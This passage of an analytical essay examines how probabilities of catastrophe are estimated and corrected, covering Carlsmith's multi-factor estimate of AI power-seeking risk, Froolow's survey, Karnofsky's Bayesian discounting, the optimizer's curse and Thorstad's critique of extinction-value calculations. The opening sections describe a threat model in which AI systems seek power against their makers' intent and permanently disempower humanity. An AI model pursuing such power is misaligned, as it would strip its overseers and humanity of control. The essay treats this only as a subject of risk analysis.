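In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used the same kind of multiplication to estimate the probability that by 2070 AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power in ways their makers did not intend.

| Factor, given the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
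| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
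| **All six** | **5%** |

"Highly capable" means that the systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power today. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives scientific research, military strategy and persuasion as examples. The last factor is close to 100 per cent because permanent loss of human control would probably be terrible, but Carlsmith leaves a small chance that it would not be.

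Carlsmith did not claim much precision, and said his estimate could reasonably be anywhere from 0.1 to 40 per cent. He later raised it to more than 10 per cent.

Some readers suspected Carlsmith of committing the multiple-stage fallacy that Yudkowsky had described. He took the worry seriously and added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer factors and as a list of ways the catastrophe could fail to happen. But he still wanted to split claims into parts, because a single overall guess can hide how many things have to go wrong.

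He also considered routes to catastrophe that the six factors leave out. Nearly any catastrophe of this kind has to involve the last three factors. But people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or deploy them by accident even though they do not look attractive to use. Carlsmith thought such cases made up no more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10 per cent instead of 5.

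Carlsmith asked critics to say which of his numbers were wrong or which routes he had missed. He doubted that many people who rejected his conclusion would accept all six numbers and object only to the method. JGWeissman had made a similar demand in 2011, but Carlsmith had published a calculation that critics could examine.

### Froolow's correction

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-making foundation, offered prizes for essays that changed its views on AI. It estimated that if someone invents AGI, the chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI is 15 per cent. It gave 3 per cent as an example of an answer that would make it change direction. Froolow's entry was *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*.

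Froolow looked for models of AI risk with a probability for each step, and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it. Carlsmith's numbers did not quite fit the question because, for example, they included the chance that nobody builds the relevant AI systems by 2070. So Froolow asked people in online communities interested in AI risk for new estimates. Of the 42 who answered, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert.

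| Factor, given the earlier ones | All 42 people | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the opportunity to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 57.0% | 75.9% |
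| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **All six** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |

The experts were more worried mainly because they thought a power-seeking AGI would be much harder to contain. Froolow also asked everyone for the overall probability directly, and the average answer was 23.2 per cent.

Froolow then followed Sandberg and colleagues by having a computer randomly pick one person's answer to each question and multiply the six answers, repeating this 5,000 times. Slightly more than half of the products were below 3 per cent, while about 5 per cent were 50 per cent or higher. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent, and gave 1.6 per cent as his best single estimate.

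He explained the fall from 18.7 to 1.6 per cent by saying that high and low draws do not cancel out. If all six factors are 60 per cent, their product is 4.7 per cent. Lowering one factor to 10 per cent cuts the product to 0.8 per cent, about a sixth of its original value, while raising that factor to 100 per cent increases the product only to 7.8 per cent, less than double.

### Why wider ranges leave the average unchanged

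Froolow is right about the ratios, but an average adds up percentage points. When someone is unsure which of several probabilities is correct, the overall probability of a one-off event is the average of those probabilities, each weighted by how likely it is to be the correct one. If the uncertainties about two factors X and Y are independent, then

average of (X × Y) = (average of X) × (average of Y)

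and the same holds for six factors. Take Carlsmith's 40 per cent for the third factor. Suppose he decides that it is equally likely to be 10 or 70 per cent. His total is then either 1.3 or 9.0 per cent, and the average of those is 5.1 per cent, exactly what he had before. He could widen the ranges for all six factors in the same way, and as long as the average of each stayed the same the total would too.

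Thinking about ranges can still lower an estimate if it makes someone change an average. For example, Carlsmith might decide that 95 per cent is only the most likely value for the last factor, and that there is a one in five chance that the right value is 50 per cent. The average would then be 86 per cent, and his total would fall to 4.7 per cent. But he would need a reason to think that an average of 95 per cent was too high. The correction would also be small, not tenfold.

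Froolow's figure is so low because he used a different kind of average. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.25. Froolow took a geometric mean, as Rasmussen's team had for the control rods, but he used the odds and converted the result back into a probability. After readers questioned this, he calculated several other averages from his survey.

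| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average each question by the geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Average each question by the ordinary mean, then multiply | 9.74% |
| Multiply random draws, then take the ordinary mean | 9.65% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Multiply random draws, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

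With ordinary means, the random draws make almost no difference, as the rule about averages predicts. Froolow thought the small gap between 9.74 and 9.65 per cent came from unanswered questions. With the geometric mean of odds, the answer falls to 2.3 per cent before any random draws, so Sandberg's method cannot be the main reason for the drop.

A smaller example shows how this happens. Suppose an event requires two things, and each of them independently has a probability of either 99 or 1 per cent, with no way to tell which. The chance of both happening is 98 per cent in a quarter of cases, about 1 per cent in half of them and 0.01 per cent in a quarter. The ordinary average of these chances is 25 per cent, which is how often the event would happen over many such cases. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 2.6 per cent.

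For each factor separately, however, both kinds of average give 50 per cent, so averaging the factors first and then multiplying them gives 25 per cent with either kind. Froolow compared a figure he got by averaging first with one he got by multiplying first. In this example, the same switch produces a tenfold drop, although nobody has learned anything new.

### What the critics and Froolow said

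Most of the critics accepted that ranges are worth studying but objected to the 1.6 per cent. One of them imagined a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The chance of winning is equally likely to be 1 or 49 per cent. The overall chance is therefore 25 per cent, and the bet is worth $5 on average. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives about 9 per cent, which would lead people to turn down a good bet.

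Another criticism uses Froolow's own results. If there is a 5 per cent chance that we live in a world where the risk is at least 50 per cent, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, so the total cannot be 1.6 per cent, even if the risk in every other world is zero.

Many forecasters think the geometric mean of odds is a good default for combining several people's forecasts of the same event, because an ordinary average gives a lot of weight to whoever says the highest number. If nine people say 0.1 per cent and one says 50 per cent, the ordinary average is about 5 per cent. But Froolow described his 5,000 products as worlds we might live in, and the probabilities of such worlds call for an ordinary average. The products are also not real people's forecasts, since each can combine answers from up to six people. When real people gave their overall forecasts,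 the geometric mean of their odds was 23.2 per cent.

A few very low answers can also sharply lower the geometric mean. At one reader's suggestion, Froolow recalculated his result without the most extreme answers, and it rose to about 7 per cent.

Froolow replied that the choice of average was a side issue. He objected that the average obscures two very different situations. In his example, a house has a 10 per cent chance of catching fire each year. A builder tells the owner that the chance is 50 per cent if a man called Smith did the wiring and 1 per cent otherwise. The owner should then find out who did the wiring before she pays for expensive insurance. Froolow argued that funders should likewise spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low.

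This is good advice if there is something like Smith's wiring to discover, but a critic pointed out that the survey cannot show whether there is. One person might think that our survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. Another might think that making AI safe is either very easy, with a 99 per cent chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1 per cent chance, and have no idea which. Both would put the risk at 50 per cent, but only the second believes that research could reveal which kind of world we live in. If everyone in the survey had thought like the first person but given different answers, Froolow would still have found a wide spread of products, because the spread measures how much people disagree, not how much the risk varies between possible worlds.

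Froolow also admitted that his method fails if the factors are correlated, and he saw some sign in the survey that the same people tended to give several low answers. Such a correlation would usually make the true average higher, as it did for Trump's six stages. Grossi (2025) makes a related point in *What are the odds?* about a model in which several layers of protection guard humanity. He argues that someone with no idea how good the layers are should think disaster more likely than it might first seem, because of how the layers are related.

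### Many stars and one catastrophe

The same rule about averages applies to the invented galaxy. The chance of intelligent life at one particular star is one in a billion whether we use point estimates or ranges. Ranges matter only when we ask about all 100 billion stars together, because the same nine unknown factors apply to all of them. If those factors are very low, intelligent life is very unlikely at nearly every star at once. Point estimates rule out this possibility, and so make an empty galaxy look almost impossible.

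The chance of an empty galaxy is roughly e^-N, where N is the expected number of civilisations given the true factors. When N is uncertain, the chance is the average of e^-N over the possible values of N, which can be far larger than e^-N for the average N. Froolow quotes an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and creates 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average number of civilisations is 5 billion, but there is a 50 per cent chance that we are alone. If the coin toss instead sets the risk of a catastrophe at either 33 or 3 per cent, the chance of the catastrophe is the average, 18 per cent.

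Sandberg and colleagues therefore have a sound objection to a whole class of calculations, those that use point estimates to get from an average number of events to the chance that none occurs. They do not need to show that any estimate is too high. Carlsmith's calculation is outside that class because it multiplies factors to get the probability of a single event. So a critic who wants to lower the answer has to argue that the average for some factor is too high, or that the factors depend on one another in a way that makes the product smaller.

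Using ranges instead of single numbers can even raise the estimate of a small risk. Sandberg mentions a pathogen escaping from a laboratory, where the most likely risk may be acceptable but uncertainty about the steps can leave a substantial chance that the risk is high. Suppose an accident requires two independent steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be one in 10,000, one in 1,000 or one in 100. Multiplying the middle values gives one in a million. But the average for each step is 3.7 in 1,000, so the probability that both happen is about 14 in a million.

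The correction could lower an estimate of AI risk under a different model. Froolow noted that his model assumes people only ever invent one AGI. If there were instead 100 systems, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63 per cent. If an unknown factor made the chance either 0 for every system or 2 per cent for every system, with equal probability, the overall chance would fall to 43 per cent. The systems would then be like the stars in the Drake equation, since they might all turn out to be safe for the same reason. To use Sandberg's argument against an estimate of AI risk, a critic would have to show that the estimate counts many separate chances of disaster and ignores what they have in common.

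## Discounting every rough estimate: GiveWell's argument and the optimizer's curse

In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people should combine every estimate with what they believed beforehand, and that a rougher estimate should change their minds less. If he is right, people can discount a Fermi calculation without knowing which of its factors is wrong.

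### Karnofsky's objection

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Karnofsky objected to donors who estimate this by filling a formula with guesses and then give to whichever charity gets the highest number. Such donors often say the roughness of their guesses does not matter, because the guesses are as likely to be too low as too high.

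He thought this led to absurd choices. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. If she relies only on the formula, she should let the child drown.

A safety margin does not necessarily help. In 2010 Will Crouch, of the donors' group Giving What We Can, defended a charity that treats children for parasitic worms. The published cost was $3.40 per year of healthy life. Crouch pointed out that even if the charity wasted 26 per cent of its money, the cost would be $4.60, which was still very good. He allowed for waste, but not for the possibility that the $3.40 was wrong.

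Karnofsky had also met many people who argued that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best to support. They said that saving humanity is so valuable that "any imaginable probability of success" gives these charities a higher expected value than any others.

His alternative resembles how the website BeerAdvocate ranks beers. The site treats each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore gets 3.97, while a beer with a hundred gets 4.88. A few perfect reviews raise a little-known beer's score, but not enough to put it at the top of the list.

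### The adjustment in numbers

A person's prior is what they believed about a quantity before seeing a new estimate of it. Karnofsky's model uses a normal distribution, or bell curve, for both the prior and the error in the estimate. The standard deviation measures a curve's width, and about two thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the middle.

Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the formula for GiveWell. The adjusted value is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by one divided by the square of its standard deviation. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is X with an error of s, then

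adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = X / (1 + s²)

An estimate of 10 with an error of 0.1 hardly changes, becoming 9.9. With an error of 1 it becomes 5.

Karnofsky was most interested in estimates so rough that the right answer could easily be 0 or twice the estimate. He represented this by setting the error equal to the estimate itself, so that s = X:

adjusted value = X / (X² + 1)

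If X is 10, the adjusted value is 10/101, or about 0.1. If X is 100, it is about 0.01. Once X is above 1, a larger estimate leads to a smaller adjusted value.

### Pascal's mugging

This explains how Karnofsky's formula deals with a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that people should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite. In the puzzle, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. However unlikely his story is, he can name a number so large that paying him has the higher expected value.

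A common and seemingly cautious response is to assume a 99.99 per cent chance that the threat is empty, but this still leaves an expected value of 0.0001 × X. If the mugger claims that paying him is worth a million units, the expected value is 100 units, and he can always raise it by claiming more. Karnofsky's formula gives about a millionth of a unit for the same claim, and even less for a larger one. He liked this result because a threat to harm one person is more believable than a threat to harm a hundred.

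Many people who worry about existential risk also reject arguments from tiny probabilities. In a comment on the LessWrong version of the post, Yudkowsky wrote that people who could not argue for "a medium probability of a large impact" should not bother. He thought the arrival of smarter-than-human AI passed this test easily. According to *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a blog post answering a journalist's criticism, the AI risk movement neither depends on Pascal's mugging nor uses it very often.

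But a donation may do little to reduce even a large risk. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate may still think a particular charity has only a one in a billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. One reader replied to Yudkowsky that people who thought his institute unlikely to succeed still needed to know whether supporting it was rational. Karnofsky's argument was about the value of donations, so it could apply even if the risk was high.

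### Thin tails and growing errors

The strongest reply to Karnofsky is that his result depends on two assumptions. One is that the prior has thin tails, meaning that it assigns almost no probability to extreme values. The other is that the error grows in proportion to the estimate.

The table shows the effect of changing either assumption. The Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped, but it has much heavier tails. The chance that an action is worth 10 or more is about one in 10^23 under Karnofsky's normal prior, but about 3 per cent under a Cauchy prior with half its values between −1 and 1.

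| Prior and error | Adjusted value if X = 10 | If X = 100 | If X = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prior, error equal to X | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Normal prior, error always 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| Cauchy prior, error equal to X | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cauchy prior, error always 10 | 0.89 | 98 | 1,000 |

The adjusted value falls as the estimate grows only if the prior is normal and the error grows faster than the square root of the estimate. With a heavy-tailed prior and a growing error, the adjusted value levels off just below 1. With a heavy-tailed prior and a fixed error, someone who sees a very large estimate should accept nearly all of it.

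It is reasonable to assume that the mugger's error grows with his estimate, because he can add zeros to his number without adding any evidence. But some calculations produce large numbers for better reasons. The value of deflecting an asteroid is enormous mainly because about eight billion people are alive, and we know that number quite accurately. Our estimate of the chance that a deflection would work has its own error, but that error does not grow with the number of people at risk.

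A normal prior is harder to defend. Karnofsky based his on life experience, and most actions do have small effects. But developing a vaccine can save millions of lives, so a prior that gives such large effects a probability of one in 10^23 describes the world poorly.

Yudkowsky raised a related problem with GiveWell's charts, which combined a prior centred on 0 with an estimate of 10. When both have a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives 5, which is wildly improbable under both. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who gets this result should conclude that the prior or the estimate is wrong, instead of averaging them. With the Cauchy prior, the adjusted value is 9.8, almost the same as the estimate. Another reader assumed that the charts were artificial examples meant to make the principle easy to see. That is probably right, but the mugging argument uses the same kind of prior.

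Toby Ord, who later worked with Sandberg on the Drake equation, agreed that people should adjust rough estimates, but he commented on GiveWell's post that neither a normal prior nor a log-normal one (a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten) was right for Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky answered that a log-normal prior was a reasonable approximation even for existential risk, and that most of his argument did not depend on it.

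The claim that larger threats deserve less weight does depend on it, though. Suppose the prior is log-normal, and that both the prior and the error have a standard deviation of one power of ten. If someone claims that an action is X times as valuable as a typical one, the median adjusted value is √X. A claim of a million shrinks to a thousand, but a bigger claim still leads to a bigger adjusted value. The adjusted value falls as claims grow only if the error, measured in powers of ten, also grows quickly with the claim.

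*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), a reply on LessWrong, defended charities of this kind against Karnofsky's argument. Karnofsky responded that he had always agreed with its title. He thought the possibility of an enormous benefit neither rules out a charity nor shows that it is a good one. He was objecting to the argument that any chance at all of saving humanity is enough to make a charity a good one.

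### Where the prior comes from

Different priors can lead to very different conclusions. David Barry, a reader of GiveWell's blog, started from an estimate that one kind of health charity saves a life for $100, and assumed that this put it in the top 5 per cent. If cost-effectiveness varies by a factor of 10,000 across the middle 95 per cent of charities, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If it varies only by a factor of 10, the figure is about $260. So two people can see the same estimate and disagree by a factor of 17 about the typical charity.

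Karnofsky did not think people could usually write down the right prior. He believed that his intuition drew on far more information than he could put into a formula, and preferred to state it openly and let others challenge it. A former GiveWell analyst, writing in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, found this odd. The analyst argued that if Karnofsky could describe his prior, he could do the calculation; otherwise he was using ordinary good judgement and should not call it Bayesian. The analyst thought formal adjustments worked well only for organisations with plenty of data on how past projects turned out. To show how little some probabilities mean, he described guessing the chance that someone will build a working copy of a human brain on a computer in his lifetime. He started with one in 10,000, changed it to one in 100 and settled on one in 1,000.

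Another of GiveWell's readers pointed out that charities may differ in value by many powers of ten, and that people's intuitions often don't register such differences. Someone who relies on a feeling that two causes are "both important" may miss that one is a thousand times better. He therefore wanted to see careful calculations more often.

Amodei, who derived the formula, did not think that it discredited the whole method. He described Karnofsky's argument as a practical but very general objection that explicit calculations of expected value are usually misleading because they are too hard to do well. But he was happy for people to use them to notice warning signs, and he cited properly used Fermi calculations as a good example of how effective people use numbers.

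Karnofsky's general argument did not remove the need for specific criticism either. It showed why the published figures deserved caution, but GiveWell still had to examine them to find out what was wrong. According to GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, that examination found serious flaws in a leading source of such figures for aid programmes.

### The optimizer's curse

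Rough estimates cause a further problem when someone compares several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this estimate will probably be too high, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. An option usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate is too high. In one example, three options are each worth exactly 0, and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so anyone who chooses that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

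The same thing can happen with existential risks. Suppose five threats each have a true probability of one in 1,000. An evaluator estimates each one separately, with a standard deviation of one power of ten, so about two thirds of her estimates fall between one in 10,000 and one in 100. The highest of five random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Her top estimate is therefore typically too high by a factor of about 10^1.16, or 14. It gives one threat a probability of about 1.4 per cent, although that threat is no more likely than the other four.

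The curse gets worse if she examines more threats or makes larger errors. The table gives the typical factor by which the top estimate is too high when all the threats are equally likely.

| Number of threats | Errors of one power of ten | Errors of two powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 14 | 210 |
| 10 | 35 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 320 | 100,000 |

Real differences between the options weaken the effect. If one threat is far more likely than the others, it will usually rank first even without a favourable error. In 2007, Smith and Winkler replaced some of their figures for the expected disappointment after finding a mistake in their simulation, but confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

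Smith and Winkler's remedy is essentially Karnofsky's. They start with a prior for the true values and use the estimates to update it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that they used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which part of the prior can come from the estimates themselves. If a hundred estimates vary much more than their errors could explain, the true values probably differ a lot, and each estimate needs less correction. But this requires knowing how large the errors are. Researchers can work this out for medical trials from the number of patients, but they have no comparable way to measure the errors in estimates of the probability of human extinction.

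### A model with a 50,000-fold overestimate

On 11 June 2026 the blogger titotal published a simulation of the curse in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* In each run, an evaluator estimates the probability that each of 100 threats will destroy humanity, then picks the highest estimate.

The true probabilities follow a power law, with a minimum of one in ten million in titotal's version. One threat in ten has a probability above one in a million, one in a hundred has a probability above one in 100,000, and so on. He chose a power law because earthquakes, war deaths and many other dangers roughly follow one. The evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of two powers of ten, which titotal based on how widely experts disagree.

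In one run, the evaluator gave the top-ranked threat a probability of 6.64 per cent when the true figure was 0.00002 per cent. Over several thousand runs, the top estimate was too high by a median factor of about 60,000. titotal then changed the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| 100 threats, errors of two powers of ten | 60,000 |
| 10 threats | about 1,000 |
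| 1,000 threats | about 1,000,000 |
| Flatter power law and errors of 1.5 powers of ten | more than 100 |

The top estimate was still about ten times too high even if the evaluator tended to underestimate every threat by a factor of 1,000. Titotal could turn the overestimate into an underestimate, or raise it to a factor of a trillion, by pushing several assumptions to their limits at once. He called the 50,000 figure highly uncertain, and said that even if it were right, people should still protect themselves against nuclear war and engineered diseases.

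The first critic to comment, dan.pandori, thought the assumptions explained the whole result. In the run that titotal illustrated, the errors spanned eight orders of magnitude, but the true probabilities differed only by a factor of about 100, which dan.pandori found implausibly small for the gap between the most and least dangerous threats. titotal answered with the flatter power law in the last row of the table, which allows much larger differences. In one such run, the threats differed by seven orders of magnitude and the top estimate was still about 10,000 times too high, although the median was much lower.

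The critic was right about the main version. Under that power law, nine threats in ten lie within a factor of ten of the minimum, so the evaluator is mostly ranking nearly equal threats. This is why titotal's 60,000 is close to the 100,000 for a hundred equal threats. He admitted that the power law was the part of his argument most likely to be wrong. The evidence for it comes from comparing events of one kind, such as small and large earthquakes, while his model compares different kinds of threat.

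Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model leaves out genuinely probable threats by assumption. In the model, the chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability of 1 per cent or more is indeed only about one in 1,000. titotal chose the minimum so that the top threat would appear to have a probability of around one in 100, similar to published estimates. But a model with higher true probabilities and smaller errors could produce the same published estimates, so we cannot use them to tell which model is right.

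The median overestimate is also larger than the correction a reader should make. In most runs the top threat is almost harmless, but in a few it is very dangerous, and the reader needs the average, as with Froolow's estimate of AI risk. Under titotal's main assumptions, a threat estimated at 1 per cent has an average true probability of about one in 85,000, so the right correction is a factor of about 850 rather than the median overestimate of 50,000.

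Jack_S also doubted that the curse explains present concern about AI. He argued that several people identified the danger independently, often before anyone ranked it against other threats, and that many later changed their estimates in response to evidence. titotal had suggested that the first people to rank the threats overestimated AI, and that others in a close-knit community copied their mistake. The simulation shows what happens when someone picks the highest of many noisy estimates, but it doesn't show whether people came to worry about AI that way.

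The simulation's most useful comparison may be between 50 "grounded" threats, whose estimates have errors of one order of magnitude, and 50 "speculative" threats, whose estimates have errors of two orders of magnitude. The true probabilities have the same distribution in both groups. In the median case, the top speculative threat seemed 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one. Unequal uncertainty alone could therefore produce a gap like the one in Toby Ord's estimates, which put the risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war.

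A reader called MaxReith drew a practical lesson from this. If all the estimates have equally large errors, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best choice, even if that estimate is inflated, because the adjustment shrinks the estimates without changing their order. If some estimates are much rougher than others, a threat with a lower but better-grounded estimate may deserve priority. This supports Karnofsky's preference for solid evidence without relying on his assumption about thin tails.

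### How large the correction should be

Karnofsky's adjustment is a general objection because it applies to every estimate that contains error, whatever its factors. Anyone who applies it moves the estimate towards their prior instead of discarding it, and how far they move it depends on the case.

Suppose someone has only a vague idea of how many new cars Americans buy in a year, and her prior has a standard deviation of one power of ten. A Fermi calculation gives a number ten times higher than she expected, but she thinks its error is typically only a factor of 2. The adjustment then lowers the estimate by about 17 per cent, which hardly matters.

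Now suppose she thinks the probability of some catastrophe is about 0.1 per cent, again give or take one power of ten, and sees a calculation that gives 10 per cent. If the calculation's error is typically two powers of ten, the middle of her adjusted range is only about 0.25 per cent. If the error is typically one power of ten, the middle is 1 per cent. The same rule barely changes one estimate and divides another by 40, so to justify a large discount a critic has to say how rough the estimate is, not just that it is rough, and what prior he is using, and others can dispute both.

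Jim Buhler, another of titotal's readers, questioned whether a suitable prior always exists. Someone who hears about a new health programme knows how well similar programmes have worked, so they have reason to doubt an extraordinary claim about it. It is much less clear that this experience is relevant to a project to prevent extinction. Without a reason to choose a particular prior, a critic cannot say how large the correction should be, or even whether it should raise or lower the estimate.

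The person who made the estimate can also reduce the discount by adding independent estimates, without defending any single factor. Karnofsky gave more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. If four independent calculations each have an error of two powers of ten, their average on a logarithmic scale has an error of only one. In the catastrophe example, if the four averaged 10 per cent, her adjusted figure would rise from 0.25 to 1 per cent. Averaging would not have this effect if the people who made the calculations had copied their assumptions from one another.

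The correction can also raise an estimate. Ord said he would adjust a rough figure upwards if it was below average for its kind. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 0.4 per cent, a reader who had previously put it at 20 per cent should have ended up in between. A sceptic who uses Karnofsky's argument against high estimates of risk has to accept it against very low ones too.

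## Two criticisms that named the faulty step: the value of preventing extinction and the AI 2027 timelines

A reader can apply Karnofsky's discount without knowing where a calculation went wrong. The philosopher David Thorstad instead looked for the faulty steps in calculations of how much good it does to reduce extinction risk, and the blogger titotal did the same for a forecast of when AI will be able to replace AI researchers. In both cases their opponents accepted many details of the criticism. But titotal's main correction moved the forecast date back by only about nine months, and Thorstad's opponents kept their conclusion.

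### Bostrom's hundred million lives

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom claimed that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives. As a conservative case, he imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. A millionth of a percentage point is 10^-8, so the reduction saves on average

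10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objected that humanity has to survive every later century as well as this one. A billion years is ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction is r in each century, the cumulative risk, or the chance of extinction at some point in N centuries, is

1 − (1 − r)^N

The chance of surviving all of them is (1 − r)^N. When N is ten million, this is almost zero unless r is extremely small.

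| Risk of extinction per century | Chance of surviving ten million centuries |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | a decimal point followed by more than 900,000 zeros |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4 × 10^-44 |
| 1.84 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 37% |

To raise humanity's chance of lasting a billion years from almost nothing to a millionth of one per cent, people would have to bring the risk down to about two in a million per century and keep it there. (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million, a small error that doesn't affect his argument.) Toby Ord puts the risk this century at about one in six, so this seemingly tiny improvement would require making every century nearly 100,000 times safer than this one.

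Thorstad also doubts that anyone alive today can do much about the risk a million centuries from now. He thinks people should estimate the value of lowering the risk in this century or the next few, because that is the risk they can influence.

Bostrom's calculation can also be read as a Fermi calculation that leaves out a factor, the probability that humanity survives the other 9,999,999 centuries given that it survives this one. Multiplying 10^16 by 10^-8 treats this probability as 1.

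### Background risk and birth rates

The second mistake Thorstad describes is ignoring background risk, meaning all the dangers that a project leaves unchanged. His example is a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie on preventing biological catastrophes. They imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk of such a catastrophe by 1 per cent of its current level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, which makes 10^16 years of life, and divided the cost by the average number of life-years saved:

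cost per life-year = $250 billion / (biological risk × 0.01 × 10^16)

They estimated the biological risk in three ways and got very different answers, but concluded that the spending was worthwhile under all three estimates.

If humanity faces a total extinction risk of 20 per cent in every century, however, it can expect to last only about five more centuries, not 10,000. Preventing extinction now then gains about 2,000 times less than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. At a total risk of 1 per cent, humanity can expect about 100 more centuries, and the gain is 100 times less than they assumed. The table shows the resulting cost of saving one year of life. It corrects two of Thorstad's figures to match the inputs, changing $5.00 to $0.50 and $13 to $25.

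| Biological risk per century | Original cost | Total risk 20%, spending helps in every century | Total risk 20%, spending helps only in this century | Total risk 1%, spending helps only in this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 to 1 in 50 | $0.13 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 | $25 to $50 |
| 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |
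| 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,000 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities, a figure he takes from GiveWell's estimates. If the spending helps only in this century, it costs less per life-year than those charities only in the first row with a total risk of 1 per cent.

If existential risk is high and never falls, preventing any one disaster is less valuable, because another will probably follow soon. This is surprising because people who want more work on existential risk usually argue that the risk is high.

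The third mistake concerns birth rates. Bostrom and others multiply the number of people a region could support by the time humanity might live there. Thorstad replies that people have stopped having as many children as they could feed. Women have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than 5 in 1965, and demographers expect the world's population to start falling by about 2100. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if fertility settled at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if nothing drove humanity extinct. With 30 billion future lives instead of 10^16, Bostrom's 10^-8 reduction in risk saves 300 lives on average instead of a hundred million.

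Assumptions about population growth affect the estimated value of preventing extinction even if humanity is expected to settle the galaxy. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared spending a million dollars on preventing extinction with spending it on global health. He assumed that settlers would spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and found that preventing extinction was better if the annual risk of extinction was below 0.0135 per cent. Thorstad kept the rest of the model but assumed that each colony would take a thousand years to fill up before it sent people to a star five light-years away. The threshold fell to 0.00145 per cent, so the annual risk would have to be about nine times lower for the same conclusion to hold.

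### Ord's reply

Toby Ord, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for the paper, accepted the arithmetic behind the first alleged mistake and doubted that Bostrom would dispute it, but he denied that Bostrom had made a mistake. Surviving for a billion years requires an average risk of roughly one in a billion per year, and some animals have come close to that. The nautilus family, for example, has lasted about 500 million years. Bostrom needs only a small chance, say one in a million, that humanity will become that safe, and the project he is evaluating only has to help humanity survive until then.

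Ord is right about what the project has to do. However, a one in a million chance doesn't restore Bostrom's figure, because multiplying by that missing factor reduces a hundred million lives to 100. Ord's best guess for the chance was much higher, and he could also count futures larger than Bostrom's conservative case.

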